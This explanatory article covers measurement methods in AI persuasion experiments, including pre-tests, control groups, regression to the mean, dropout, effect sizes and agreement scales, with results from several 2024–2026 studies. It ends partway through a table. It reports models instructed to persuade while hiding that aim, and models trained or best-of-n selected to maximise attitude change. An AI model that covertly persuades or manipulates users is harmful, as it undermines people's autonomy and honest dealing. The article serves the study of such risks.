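# Measuring Beliefs Before and After a Conversation in Experiments on AI Persuasion

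## How a persuasion experiment with an AI conversation is built

Experiments on AI persuasion test whether a conversation with a large language model (a program such as ChatGPT, which writes text in reply to text) changes what people believe, what they favour or what they do. Most of them are online surveys with a chat window in the middle. Researchers ask participants for their view on some matter, let them exchange messages with a model, and then ask the same question again. The first measurement is the pre-test. The second, which researchers take directly after the conversation, is the post-test. (Survey methodologists also use "pretest" for a trial run of a questionnaire, which is a different thing.)

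In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published experiments in which a chatbot weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. The political experiments that followed were much bigger. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues enrolled 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom and covered 707 political issues in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). The main result of such experiments is usually a number of points on a scale, and its meaning depends on the comparison group and the exact question participants answered.

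### One participant from start to finish

An imaginary participant, Ruth, signs up for a paid survey through Prolific, a website where researchers recruit people for studies. Her session follows the design Hackenburg and colleagues used in all three of their 2025 experiments. She passes a short writing test, reads a consent form that mentions she may talk with an AI model, and gives her age and other personal details. Software then randomly picks a political issue for her, in this case whether to lower the speed limit in towns to 20 miles an hour. She rates three statements about the issue from 0 to 100 and writes down why she holds her view.

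The software then assigns her at random to a type of conversation. If she is in the treatment group, the model has hidden instructions to persuade her of a stance the researchers chose in advance, perhaps by a particular method such as giving many facts. She must take between two and ten turns; the persuasive conversations in these experiments averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Afterwards she rates the same three statements again, explains any change in her own words, answers some questions about the conversation and reads a debriefing about the study.

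The debriefing matters because researchers often hide the experiment's purpose until the end. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, instructed their models not to reveal that they were trying to persuade. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, closed with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz on both. A debriefing can also serve as a measurement. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, let shoppers choose between keeping a book and taking a dollar, then told them which books had sponsors and offered the choice again. Among shoppers whose chatbot had pushed the sponsored books, the share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points.

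Some researchers also measure participants' beliefs again days, weeks or months later. In the 2025 political experiments, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of talking with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, remained after a month. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, waited five to ten months and found that an effect of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9. The models and most of the issues differed, so the two results can't be combined into a decay curve, but both are a reason to check when an effect was measured before giving it much weight.

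### Why one group is not enough

Suppose that average agreement with the 20-mile limit rises from 48 to 60 among the people who had the persuasive conversation. Some of that twelve-point rise might have happened without the conversation. Ruth has just written out her reasons, and people who do that sometimes find their reasons weaker than they expected. If the second measurement comes a month later, news of a bad accident may also have raised agreement in the meantime.

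Regression to the mean can also make beliefs appear to change. People's answers vary each time they are asked, so people selected for an extreme first answer probably gave it partly by chance, and their second answer tends to be milder even if nobody has argued with them. This can affect the conspiracy experiments, because the researchers keep only participants who rate their conspiracy theory at or above the midpoint of the scale.

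To separate the effect of persuasion from regression to the mean, experiments include a control group that goes through the same steps but chats with an AI about an unrelated topic. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had control participants talk about firefighters, the American medical system, or cats and dogs. Belief in the conspiracy theory fell by 1.4 points in that group and by 14.6 points in the group whose model argued against it, so regression to the mean had little effect in this case.

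Having the control group talk to an AI, instead of sending them straight to the second questionnaire, helps account for the effect of simply using a chatbot. This mattered in *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) because half of its twelve topics concerned chatbots themselves, and using one could plausibly change a person's mind about them. A quarter of the participants therefore chatted with an AI about travel.

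The treatment effect is the average difference the persuasive conversation makes to participants' outcomes, compared with the control group. If agreement in the control group of Ruth's experiment went from 48 to 51, the effect is roughly nine points rather than twelve, though the full calculation has some refinements. Nobody can say how much of Ruth's own change the model caused, because nobody can observe what she would have answered after a chat about cats.

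The experiment depends on assigning participants to conversations at random. If they could choose, those who picked a discussion of speed limits with an AI might be more curious or less settled in their views, and might have changed their minds more whatever the model wrote. Random assignment makes the conversation people get independent of what they are like. The groups still differ by chance, but in a large sample these differences are small, and researchers can check them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) divided 1,500 people into three groups whose average attitudes before the conversation were 51.3, 49.6 and 49.3 on a 100-point scale, well within the range expected by chance.

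Dropouts can make the groups less comparable. In the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, about 5% of people in the debunking dialogue left before the final rating, compared with 2.4% of the control group, and those who left may have been the ones the model had annoyed. Because the experiment included a pre-test, Costello and colleagues could rerun the analysis as if every dropout had stayed at their first rating. The effect was still about 12.5 points.

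Control groups chat about an unrelated topic in some studies but do something else in others, so a reader comparing results needs to check. Akbulut and colleagues had control participants turn over information cards that favoured one side, so the comparison measures what a conversation adds to one-sided reading. This is a harder test than a comparison with small talk. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), the control group did a reflection exercise. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), everyone had the persuasive conversation but the control group was not warned about it, so the difference between groups is the effect of the warning, not of the AI.

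A control conversation does not remove demand effects, in which a participant such as Ruth may guess what the researchers hope to see and oblige them. A model that argues for lower speed limits gives her a fairly obvious clue that a chat about cats does not, so some of the difference between the groups can come from politeness rather than a change in belief.

### What the conversation might change

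Studies in this literature use the word "belief" for several things, and one can change without the others. The invented figures below show what Ruth might report before and after a conversation in which the model gave her a lot of evidence from other towns.

| What the researchers measure | Ruth's question or choice | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in a factual claim | How confident is she that "Towns that lowered the limit to 20 had fewer road deaths afterwards" is true (0–100)? | 55 | 85 |
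| Credence | How probable is it that injuries on her own town's roads would fall in the year after a change? | 60% | 65% |
| Attitude | How far does she agree that "The speed limit in towns should be 20" (0–100)? | 35 | 36 |
| Certainty | How sure is she of that opinion (0–100)? | 80 | 60 |
| Intention | How likely is she to sign a petition for the lower limit (0–100)? | 10 | 10 |
| Behaviour | Does she sign when the petition appears on her screen? | – | No |

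Ruth's views are coherent. She has learned something about other towns, thinks her own is different because most of its accidents happen on the bypass, and still dislikes slow journeys. A researcher would report a striking success for the AI if they had only the first row, but a failure if they had only the third.

A factual claim is true or false whatever Ruth thinks of it, but her attitude is an evaluation, for or against, so no later discovery could show that her answer of 35 was wrong. Credence is narrower than confidence in a claim because it must obey the rules of probability. If Ruth thinks there is a 65% chance that injuries will fall, she must put the chance that they won't at 35%, and she cannot think a fall of at least a tenth is more likely than a fall of any size. People who move a slider between "definitely false" and "definitely true" don't commit to following these rules,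 even when the slider runs from 0 to 100 and looks like a probability scale.

Certainty causes the most confusion because only some scales measure it. On a truth slider, the distance from the midpoint shows how sure the person is. But somebody can be mildly in favour of a policy and quite sure of that view, so an agreement scale doesn't capture certainty. For this reason, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* measured attitude, confidence and importance on three separate scales. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) also treats a person's stance and the strength of the belief as separate outcomes. In its fact-checking task, participants' answers bunched more at the two ends of the scale after they saw an AI's suggestion. The average can stay the same when this happens, if as many people move toward one end as toward the other.

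A conversation that changes what people say they support may not change what they do. In the 2026 petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants whether they wished to sign a real petition, but counted as signers only those who went to a separate website, entered a name and an email address, and pressed the button. Across the fifteen versions of the conversation in the first experiment, how much a version raised support for a petition was almost unrelated to how much it raised signing (the correlation was 0.05). This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because fifteen noisy points could hide a moderate relationship. But the second experiment had a similar result: the instruction to supply facts about the issue ranked first for its effect on attitudes and last for its effect on signing.

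### Reliability, validity and the four kinds of instrument

A measure is reliable if it gives nearly the same reading when the thing it measures has not changed. Ruth might put the slider at 35, then at 41 ten minutes later, even though she thought only about cats in between. Researchers reduce this variation by averaging the answers to several questions. They often report Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 as those answers become more closely correlated. In *Just the Facts*, alpha was .91 for a six-question scale of open-minded thinking but only .62 for a pair of questions about counterarguments that participants had already encountered. Alpha can't be calculated for the main outcome, each person's rating of the conspiracy theory, because it is a single question. For single questions, the control group is the best guide to reliability, since its members answer twice with nothing relevant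 in between.

A measure is valid if it captures what the researchers claim it captures. If Ruth marks the statement about road deaths as false because it sounds like a slogan of people she dislikes, her rating is a poor measure of what she thinks happened, even if she would give the same rating again. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026), a paper on software that criticises study designs, lists some known hazards: response scales that suggest to people what is normal, the order of the questions, careless answering, and participants' guesses about what the researchers want.

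Random measurement error makes an estimate less precise, but a few thousand more participants will mostly fix that. A systematic error caused by the conversation, such as politeness towards the researchers, stays the same size however many people take part.

Researchers can use four broad types of measure. Agreement scales ask participants how far they agree with a statement of opinion. They suit attitudes and are the most common measure in political experiments. For factual claims, participants rate how true a claim is, usually from 0 to 100, or state a probability. The third type adds payment to these factual questions. A scoring rule pays participants according to the probability they stated and what turns out to be true, and researchers call the scheme incentive-compatible if a truthful answer earns the most on average. Scoring requires a fact to compare the answer with, so this method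 doesn't work for opinions. The fourth type is behaviour, such as signing a petition, donating or buying something. Behaviour is harder to fake out of politeness, but a participant who signs a petition after talking to the model may be acting on a view they already held.

### Measuring twice, or only afterwards

A randomized experiment doesn't require a pre-test. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average at the start, so a difference between them at the end is an effect of the conversation, apart from chance variation. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, describe this post-only design as the most common one among survey experiments in political science. Its weakness is that people's initial attitudes vary widely. In the transparency experiment above, attitudes before the conversation had a standard deviation (a measure of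 typical spread) of about 25 points, which makes an effect of nine points hard to detect.

A pre-test lets researchers compare each participant's final answer with her starting point, which removes much of the variation between people and gives a more precise estimate from the same number of participants. Some researchers distrust pre-tests because a participant who has just given an answer may stick to it to be consistent. She may also follow the conversation differently because she now knows the topic, an effect called pre-test sensitization. Clifford and colleagues compared designs with and without a pre-test in six studies and found that they tended to give the same results.

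Some outcomes can't easily be measured both before and after the conversation. A participant cannot sign the same petition twice, and asking for money before the conversation would affect how they respond to the same request afterwards. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with professional fundraisers, they measured donations to Save the Children only after the conversation and again about four and a half months later. As a substitute for a pre-test, they used participants' earlier ratings of the charity and of their own willingness to give.

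## Turning two ratings into an estimate of persuasion

A researcher with a pre-test and a post-test from every participant can estimate the treatment effect in three ways. The simplest is to subtract the control group's average post-test from the treatment group's, without using the pre-test. The second is to compare the two groups' average change scores, where a person's change score is their post-test minus their pre-test. The third is covariate adjustment, which compares the post-tests of people in different groups who gave the same pre-test answer.

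In a large randomized experiment, the three methods usually give similar estimates. In the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, average belief fell from 80.49 to 65.89 among people who had the debunking dialogue, and from 80.62 to 79.22 in the control group. The difference in post-tests is 13.3 points and the difference in change scores is 13.2. Covariate adjustment, which Costello and colleagues used, also gives 13.2. The groups began only 0.13 points apart, so there was almost no baseline difference to correct. The choice of method matters more when the groups' starting averages differ, and it can more than halve the number of participants an experiment needs.

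### When the groups don't start level

Suppose the true effect in Ruth's speed-limit experiment is nine points. The treatment group goes from 48 to 60, and a control group that also started at 48 would have finished at 51. But by chance the control group contains more people who dislike the lower limit, so it starts at 43. Opinions measured twice don't match perfectly, so a group that starts five points lower might finish only four points lower, at 47.

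The difference in post-tests is now 60 minus 47, or 13 points, which is too high because it includes the treatment group's head start as part of the conversation's effect. The difference in change scores is 12 minus 4, or 8 points, which is too low. It subtracts the whole five-point head start, although one point of it would have faded anyway.

Covariate adjustment subtracts only the part of the head start that would have lasted. The researcher fits the equation

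post-test = a + b × pre-test + c × group

where "group" is 1 for the persuasive conversation and 0 for the control conversation. The slope b is the number of points by which the post-test rises, on average, for each extra point on the pre-test, and c is the treatment effect. Here b is 0.8, so the adjustment is 0.8 × 5 = 4 points and the estimate is 13 − 4 = 9.

*The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score* (Clifton and Clifton, 2019) shows that comparing change scores is the same as fixing b, the coefficient on the baseline rating, at 1. Comparing post-tests alone fixes it at 0. The main reason to prefer covariate adjustment is that it estimates b from the data.

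None of the three methods is biased if the researcher assigned people at random. In another run of the experiment, the control group might have started too high, and the errors would have gone the other way. But these errors make the estimate vary more from one run to the next, and a researcher usually runs the experiment only once.

Papers can be confusing on this point because a model can use the change score as its outcome and still adjust for the pre-test. In that case, c is exactly the same as when the outcome is the post-test, as Clifton and Clifton show algebraically. Costello and colleagues do this in their Bayesian analyses, where the outcome is "belief reduction" but the model also includes the pre-test. So a graph of average reductions may rest on covariate adjustment even if its axis looks like a plain change score.

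### What a pre-test is worth in participants

The gain in precision depends on r, the correlation between pre-test and post-test, which is 1 if the first answer predicts the second perfectly and 0 if it doesn't help at all. If the two sets of answers have the same standard deviation, subtracting b times the pre-test from the post-test leaves a variance of 1 − 2br + b² times the post-test's variance. This multiplier is 1 when b = 0 and 2(1 − r) when b = 1. It is smallest when b = r, where it equals 1 − r².

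The number of participants needed is proportional to this variance (Walters, Jacques and colleagues, 2019, *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment*). The table applies the paper's formulas to a study that needs an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, when answers have a standard deviation of 25. The figures in brackets are participants per group.

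| Estimator | Relative variance | If r = 0.8 | If r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in post-tests | 1 | 1.00 (1,090) | 1.00 (1,090) |
| Difference in change scores | 2(1 − r) | 0.40 (436) | 1.20 (1,308) |
| Covariate adjustment | 1 − r² | 0.36 (392) | 0.84 (916) |

When ratings before and after the conversation correlate at 0.8, asking the pre-test question reduces the sample needed for the same precision by almost two-thirds, and change scores and covariate adjustment work nearly equally well. At 0.4, change scores are less precise than ignoring the pre-test, because subtracting a poorly correlated first answer adds more noise than it removes. The break-even point is 0.5. At any correlation, covariate adjustment is at least as precise as ignoring the pre-test, apart from a trivial loss from estimating the slope in small samples.

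It's hard to know r in advance. Walters and colleagues collected 464 correlations from 20 health trials and found an average of 0.50, with the middle half between 0.41 and 0.60. Those patients answered again between a week and two years later, and the correlation was lower over longer gaps. Participants in an AI experiment answer twice within one session, so their correlation should be higher, at least in the control group. In the treatment group, persuasion itself lowers the correlation, because some people change their ratings a lot and others not at all.

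The first experiment of *Just the Facts* is a useful check on the formulas because its two standard deviations differ widely. In the standard debunking dialogue, ratings had a standard deviation of 15.6 before the conversation and 24.6 after it. Together with the published confidence interval, these figures imply a correlation of about 0.55. With that correlation, the formula for equal variances gives a change score a relative variance of 0.90, but the full formula, which allows for different spreads, gives 0.71. Covariate adjustment gives 0.70, almost the same as the change score, because its best slope is r multiplied by 24.6/15.6, or about 0.86, which is close to the slope of 1 that a change score assumes.

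### Losing participants to a longer survey

A pre-test makes a study more expensive because researchers pay participants for their time. Diaz and Rossiter (2025), in *Balancing Precision and Retention in Experimental Design*, give the example of a five-minute survey of 1,000 people that costs about $1,333 on Prolific. Adding four questions that take a minute in total would raise the cost to $1,600. A researcher with only $1,333 could then survey only about 833 people.

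By the variance formula, a pre-test used for covariate adjustment makes the estimate more precise, despite the smaller sample, if r² is larger than the share of participants given up. In this example the share is one-sixth, so the correlation has to exceed about 0.41. If the pre-test meant giving up half the sample, the correlation would have to exceed 0.71.

The evidence fits the rule fairly well. In a draft with the same title, Diaz and Rossiter (2023) simulated an experiment that had a 45% chance of detecting a real effect with post-tests alone. Adding a pre-test and losing a quarter of the sample raised the chance to 58% when the correlation was 0.75, but lowered it to 36% when the correlation was 0.25. For the published version, Diaz and Rossiter reran three political science experiments with and without pre-tests. In two of them, the correlation was about 0.70, and the pre-test design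 needed only about half as many participants to match the precision of the ordinary design. In the third, they could ask only a related question beforehand, which correlated at 0.28 with the outcome. The estimate was less precise with that question than without it, but each design had only about 210 people, and Diaz and Rossiter attributed the result mainly to chance.

A pre-test also makes the survey longer, so more people may quit. In the reruns, under 1% of participants dropped out of either single-session experiment, whichever design they had. In an experiment spread over three sessions, 14.2% dropped out with a pre-test and 13.0% without one.

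A pre-test adds even less relative time in AI persuasion experiments, because the conversation takes up most of the session. One slider question takes a few seconds, while the chats in the 2025 political experiments averaged nine minutes. The conspiracy experiments already need a pre-test to decide who is eligible. As long as answering it doesn't change how people respond to the conversation, there is little statistical reason to leave the pre-test out.

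### Why belief falls when only believers are admitted

An entry cut-off can make average belief appear to fall even if no one tries to persuade the participants. Suppose a hundred people all have a settled confidence of 48 in a conspiracy theory, but each rating they give is five points too high or too low, with equal probability. The experiment admits anyone who answers 50 or more, so about fifty people get in with a rating of 53, and the rest, who answer 43, are excluded. Fifteen minutes later, those admitted rate their belief again with the same random error. Their answers now average about 48, five points lower than before.

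This is regression to the mean. It comes from people near the cut-off, who get in only when their error is upward. Someone whose settled confidence is 90 gets in either way, so the high and low errors at that level cancel out. The size of the fall therefore depends on how noisy the answers are and how many people are close to the cut-off. In their second experiment, Costello and colleagues excluded 126 people for a rating below 50 and kept 903, whose average rating was 80.7. Most were well above the cut-off, which helps to explain why the control group's belief fell by only 1.4 points.

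A control group removes the problem if the researcher applies the cut-off before assigning people to conversations. Both groups then contain about the same share of people who qualified only because their first rating happened to be high, and those people's second ratings lower both groups' averages by about the same amount. Subtracting the control group's fall from the treatment group's leaves the effect of the conversation. The first experiment had no control conversation, so its fall of 10.9 points probably includes about 1.4 points that would have happened anyway. The problem doesn't affect comparisons between versions of the dialogue in that experiment, because every version had the same entry rule.

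Regression to the mean can also give a false impression of who is easiest to persuade. The highest first ratings contain, on average, the most upward error, so the people who gave them tend to fall furthest on the second rating. McCambridge, Kypri and McElduff (2014), in *Regression to the mean and alcohol consumption*, found this pattern in a cohort study of 967 people in New Zealand, where higher scores on a drinking questionnaire fell more over six months. An analyst who saw the same pattern in a debunking experiment might conclude that AI works best on the firmest believers.

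The remedy is again to compare the dialogue group with the control group, this time at each starting level of belief. When Costello and colleagues plotted the falls in belief against first ratings, the control group's line stayed close to zero throughout, while the dialogue group's line showed a fall across nearly the whole range. They found no clear sign that the treatment effect depended on how strongly people believed at the start.

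### People who leave before the second rating

Dropouts can bias the comparison between groups only if they leave after random assignment. Earlier dropouts just limit which people the result describes.

The second experiment of *Just the Facts* had unequal dropout. In the full-dialogue group, 18 of 354 people (5.08%) left without giving a second rating, compared with 5 of 208 (2.40%) in the control group. A third group, which read a single tailored message from the model instead of having a conversation, lost 3 of 367 (0.82%). Differences this large would rarely arise by chance.

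Eight of the 26 people left after a technical failure kept them from receiving any message from the AI, so annoyance with the model can't explain all of these departures. Dropout was still clearly highest in the dialogue after excluding people whose first message failed, at 3.72%, compared with 0.98% in the control group and 0.83% for the single message.

Costello and colleagues filled in each dropout's missing second rating with their first. This is a simple form of imputation, which means filling in a missing answer under a stated assumption. It lowered the estimated effect of the dialogue from 13.20 points to 12.51, and that of the single message from 10.33 to 10.29.

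Assuming no change is cautious, but it isn't the worst case, because an annoyed believer might have become more convinced. Even if all 26 dropouts started near 80, all 18 who left the dialogue would have finished at 100, and all five who left the control group would have finished at 0, the effect of the dialogue would still be roughly 9.5 points. Too few people are missing for any pattern of dropout to have produced the result.

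Follow-ups need much more care because many participants don't return. When the same researchers contacted participants from one of their 2024 experiments after about twelve days, 78.0% of one group and 78.7% of the other completed the survey. The similar rates are reassuring, but more than a fifth of the participants are missing. Assuming that none of them had changed their original ratings would cut the estimated effect by over a fifth, whether or not the effect had faded.

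### The same fall in several units

A reader may meet the result of the standard dialogue in the first experiment in any of these forms:

| Summary | Result |
|---|---|
| Fall in points, from 80.5 to 69.6 | 10.9 |
| Fall as a share of the starting value | 13.5% |
| Share of people starting above 50 who ended below it | 16.5% |
| Fall divided by the standard deviation before (15.6) | 0.70 |
| Fall divided by the average of the two standard deviations | 0.54 |
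| Fall divided by the standard deviation after (24.6) | 0.44 |

Points are the easiest to interpret because they refer to the slider that people used. Percentages of the starting value are much less informative than they look because they depend on which end of the scale the researcher calls zero. If the same participants had instead rated their confidence that the conspiracy theory was false, and had mirrored their answers, the average would have risen from 19.5 to 30.4, which is still a change of 10.9 points but an increase of 56%.

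The share crossing the midpoint includes a person who goes from 52 to 49 but not one who goes from 100 to 55, so it can mislead as a count of converts. It also depends on how researchers treat people who start at exactly 50, who need to drop only one point to cross. Ten of the 18 such people in this dialogue ended below the midpoint, and including them would raise the share from 16.5% to 18.6%. Costello and colleagues leave them out of the main figure. This measure also needs a control group, because some people near the midpoint would cross it without the dialogue. In the second experiment, 23.1% crossed after the dialogue and 1.5% after the control conversation.

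A standardised effect divides the change in ratings by a standard deviation, so that researchers can compare results from scales of different lengths. Choosing which standard deviation to use is difficult. The entry cut-off limited first ratings to the upper half of the slider, which makes their standard deviation of 15.6 artificially small and inflates any effect calculated with it. The standard deviation after the conversation is larger, partly because people could use the whole scale. In their first experiment, Costello and colleagues divide by the average of the two, a reasonable compromise that gives an effect of 0.54.

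The effect size in the second experiment is 0.88, calculated by subtracting the control group's change and dividing by the spread of ratings before the conversation. Ratings fell by an average of 10.9 points in the first experiment and 14.6 in the second, a difference of about a third. Comparing the two effect sizes instead would make the dialogue seem over 60% more effective in the second experiment.

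Comparisons between papers are riskier. Suppose an experiment on a political issue admits everyone, and its first answers have a standard deviation of 25, as in the sample-size example above. A change of 10.9 points would then be a standardised effect of only 0.44. Conspiracy experiments will tend to look stronger than political ones in standardised units even when people move the slider equally far, so it helps to check the change in points and the standard deviation before comparing papers.

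### Who moved, and who had room to move

An average fall of 11 points could mean that everyone became slightly less sure, or that most people ignored the model while a few abandoned the theory altogether. The standard deviations help distinguish these cases. If everyone's rating had fallen by the same amount, the standard deviation would have stayed at 15.6, but it grew to 24.6, so people must have responded very unevenly.

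The written explanations in the same experiment suggest the same thing. Costello and colleagues asked people whose rating had fallen what had persuaded them, and asked everyone else why they were not persuaded. Excluding the version in which the model avoided evidence, 584 of the coded answers came from people whose rating had fallen and 474 from everyone else, so about 45% had not lowered their rating. Since the average fall across these versions was about 11 points, the ratings that fell must have dropped by roughly 20 points or more on average.

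Individual change scores still can't show whom the model persuaded, because nobody can say how much of one person's change, such as Ruth's, the model caused. But researchers can estimate the treatment effect separately for groups that differed before the conversation. Pooling three experiments, Costello and colleagues estimated an effect of 10.7 points among people with relatively low trust in AI (one standard deviation below the average) and 17.4 points among those with relatively high trust (one standard deviation above). These are still averages, and each group probably includes people whose ratings didn't change.

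The ends of the scale also limit how much movement a study can measure. Suppose a model would move anyone 15 points towards agreement if the scale had room. On an issue where everybody starts at 50, its measured effect is 15 points. On another issue, half the participants start at 50 and half at 95. The second half can rise only five points before reaching 100, so the average effect is 10 points, even though the model is just as persuasive. A ranking of political issues by how far opinion moved may therefore partly reflect how many people already agreed.

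In conspiracy experiments, the ceiling mostly hides backlash, because participants start at around 80 out of 100 on average. If the conversation hardens the view of someone who began at 95, the slider can record a rise of five points at most, while someone who gives up the same belief can fall by 95. Covariate adjustment doesn't solve this, because it works with the numbers people were able to give. It also usually assumes that the relation between the two ratings is a straight line, when it bends near the ends of the scale. Some researchers convert ratings to log-odds, which stretches the ends, but this makes sense only if participants meant their answers as probabilities.

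## Agreement scales for political opinions

What an agreement scale measures depends on how researchers word the statement and what kind of answers they offer beneath it.

### Building the question

A researcher begins with a statement that takes a side, such as "The speed limit in towns should be 20". Supporters and opponents of that limit could agree equally strongly with a neutral statement such as "Speed limits matter". The researcher then chooses a response format, usually either labelled points or a slider. Labelled points offer a few answers, often five or seven, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". A slider usually has labels only at its ends and records a number between 0 and 100. Finally, the researcher decides whether to ask one question or average the answers to several.

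In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues showed participants a policy and asked whether they opposed or supported it, how far they agreed that it "would be a bad idea", and how far they agreed that it "would have good consequences". The researchers subtracted the second answer from 100 so that a higher number always meant more support. If Ruth answers 35, 70 and 40, the 70 becomes 30 and her score is the average of 35, 30 and 40, which is 35.

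Some of the policy statements included a cost. One was that the UK should reach net zero emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing become more expensive. This wording discourages people from supporting a policy just because it sounds pleasant, but it makes a change of answer harder to interpret. A participant might go from 40 to 60 after talking to the model because she cares more about the climate, or because she now believes that prices would hardly rise. The second is a change in a factual belief, but both appear on the scale as the same 20-point increase.

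### Four faults and their remedies

Some people tend to agree with whatever a survey states, a habit that survey researchers call acquiescence. Researchers usually correct for this by wording some of the questions in the opposite direction. Suppose Ruth adds six points to her answer whenever a question asks if she agrees. Her "good consequences" and "bad idea" answers both go up by six, but the "bad idea" answer is reversed for scoring, so the two errors cancel. However, some participants won't notice the change of direction. A keen supporter who puts all three sliders at 90 gets a score of 63 instead of 90. If he reads more carefully at the post-test, his score rises by 27 points although his opinion hasn't changed.

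The starting position of a slider can also affect the answers. If the handle starts at 50, people in a hurry may leave it there or drag it only a short way. Researchers can avoid this by hiding the handle until the participant clicks on the line. Starting the post-test slider at the participant's pre-test answer would be a worse mistake, because leaving the handle in place would be the easiest response and the experiment would underestimate persuasion.

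Unequal steps are mainly a problem for scales with labelled points. Numbering five labels from 1 to 5 assumes that going from "neither" to "agree" is as big a change as going from "agree" to "strongly agree". If one model mostly causes the first change and another mostly causes the second, their ranking by persuasiveness depends on that assumption. Researchers can report how many people chose each label, or check whether a different spacing changes the ranking. A slider has no intermediate labels to number, but a move from 50 to 60 may still not mean the same as a move from 85 to 95.

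The fourth fault is the ceiling effect, and the best remedy is to choose issues on which opinion is divided. Hackenburg and colleagues picked the ten issues for the first conversation of their first experiment partly because public support for them was moderate. They chose the other 697 issues for their relevance and clear wording.

These faults do less harm in an experiment than in an opinion poll, because comparing the treatment group with the control group removes any error the two share. They bias the estimate only when they affect the groups differently, for instance if a long friendly argument makes people more inclined to agree with the next statement they read.

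### Why researchers average several answers

Reliability, expressed as a number, is the share of the variance in people's answers that comes from real differences between them and not from error. If a single question has reliability ρ, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k comparable questions:

reliability of the average = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between questions is ρ = 0.6, the average of three questions has a reliability of 1.8/2.2, or about 0.82. Two questions would give 0.75, five 0.88 and ten 0.94, so most of the benefit comes from the first few.

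The formula works because averaging answers cancels some of the error while preserving the real differences between respondents. Suppose answers to one question have a standard deviation of 30, and so a variance of 900, of which 540 comes from real differences and 360 from error. Averaging three questions keeps the real variance at 540 but divides the error variance by three, to 120. The real share of the variance is then 540/660, which is again 0.82.

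Asking three questions instead of one can greatly reduce the number of participants needed. If nobody's real attitude changes and the errors in the two measurements are independent, the correlation between pre-test and post-test equals the reliability. Adjusting for the pre-test then leaves a variance of 900 × (1 − 0.6²) = 576 with one question, but only about 218 with three. For an 80% chance of detecting a three-point effect, the researcher needs about 1,000 people per group with one question and about 380 with three.

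A real study will gain less than this, because the errors in three answers on the same screen are not independent. If Ruth misreads the policy, all three of her answers will be wrong in the same direction.

### What the scale showed about 19 models

Hackenburg and colleagues used their three questions in all three experiments, which ran from December 2024 to May 2025 and covered 19 models and 707 issues. Some people joined more than one experiment, so the total of 76,977 participants represents 42,357 different people. Anyone who returned had already had the chance to read a debriefing about AI persuasion.

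Control participants chatted about subjects such as dogs, iPhones or working from home. The researchers estimated effects using covariate adjustment. The paper gives these effects in "percentage points", but they are points on the slider, so an effect of nine doesn't mean that nine people in a hundred changed sides.

People who talked with GPT-4o ended 2.9 points closer to the model's side than people who read a 200-word message it had written (95% interval 1.5 to 4.4). For GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.6 points (2.6 to 4.7).

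#### Model size

Hackenburg and colleagues measured a model's size by the amount of computation used to train it. Commercial models also differ in their post-training, the further training that shapes how a model behaves in conversation, and developers keep the details secret. To isolate the effect of size, the researchers gave open models from the Qwen and Llama families the same post-training on ordinary conversations. Among these models, each tenfold increase in computation added 1.83 points of persuasion (1.42 to 2.25). The smallest model moved people by 1.2 points, with an interval that just included zero, and the largest moved them by 8.7.

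With the commercial models included, the gain per tenfold increase was 1.59 points (1.07 to 2.13). But among models that developers had post-trained themselves it was only 0.32, and the interval ran from −1.18 to 1.85, so the experiments couldn't show whether size mattered there. The third experiment compared four commercial models directly:

| Model | Effect in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
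| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 11.76 | 10.92 to 12.61 |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.51 | 9.66 to 11.36 |
| Grok-3 | 9.05 | 7.92 to 10.18 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 8.62 | 7.83 to 9.42 |

The two versions of GPT-4o are probably the same size, and GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 are probably much larger than either. Across all conditions in that experiment, the newer GPT-4o beat the older one by 3.50 points (2.91 to 4.09). This is more than twice the gain the overall trend predicts from ten times as much computation. OpenAI's changes to post-training seem the most likely explanation, though outsiders don't know what those changes were.

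#### Training a model to persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to make models more persuasive. In one method, they trained a second model on 56,283 conversations from the first experiment to predict how persuasive a conversation would be. The persuading model drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted score. This added 2.32 points for the open models (1.89 to 2.75) but only 0.63 for the commercial ones (0.21 to 1.05). Training the open models to imitate the most successful conversations, a simpler method, added 0.26 points, which was not distinguishable from zero (−0.17 to 0.69).

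The paper's headline claim is that post-training increased persuasiveness by as much as 51%. That figure comes from the small Llama model with eight billion parameters, whose persuasive effect rose from 5.9 to 9.0 points. The same three-point gain would have been an increase of about a quarter for the newer GPT-4o.

Choosing replies this way makes the quality of the scale more important. The second model learned to predict movement on the sliders, so if some replies raise ratings by making people feel obliged to agree, the method would favour those replies as well as the convincing ones.

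#### Instructions and personal information

In most of the persuasive conversations, the software gave the model one of eight instructions at random. The basic instruction was to be as persuasive as possible. The table shows how many points each of the other seven gained or lost relative to it. Some intervals in the last column are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Instruction | Exp. 1, first chat | Exp. 1, second chat | Exp. 2 | Exp. 3 | Weighted average |
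|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give facts and evidence | 1.41 | 2.65 | 2.05 | 2.81 | 2.29 (1.84 to 2.75) |
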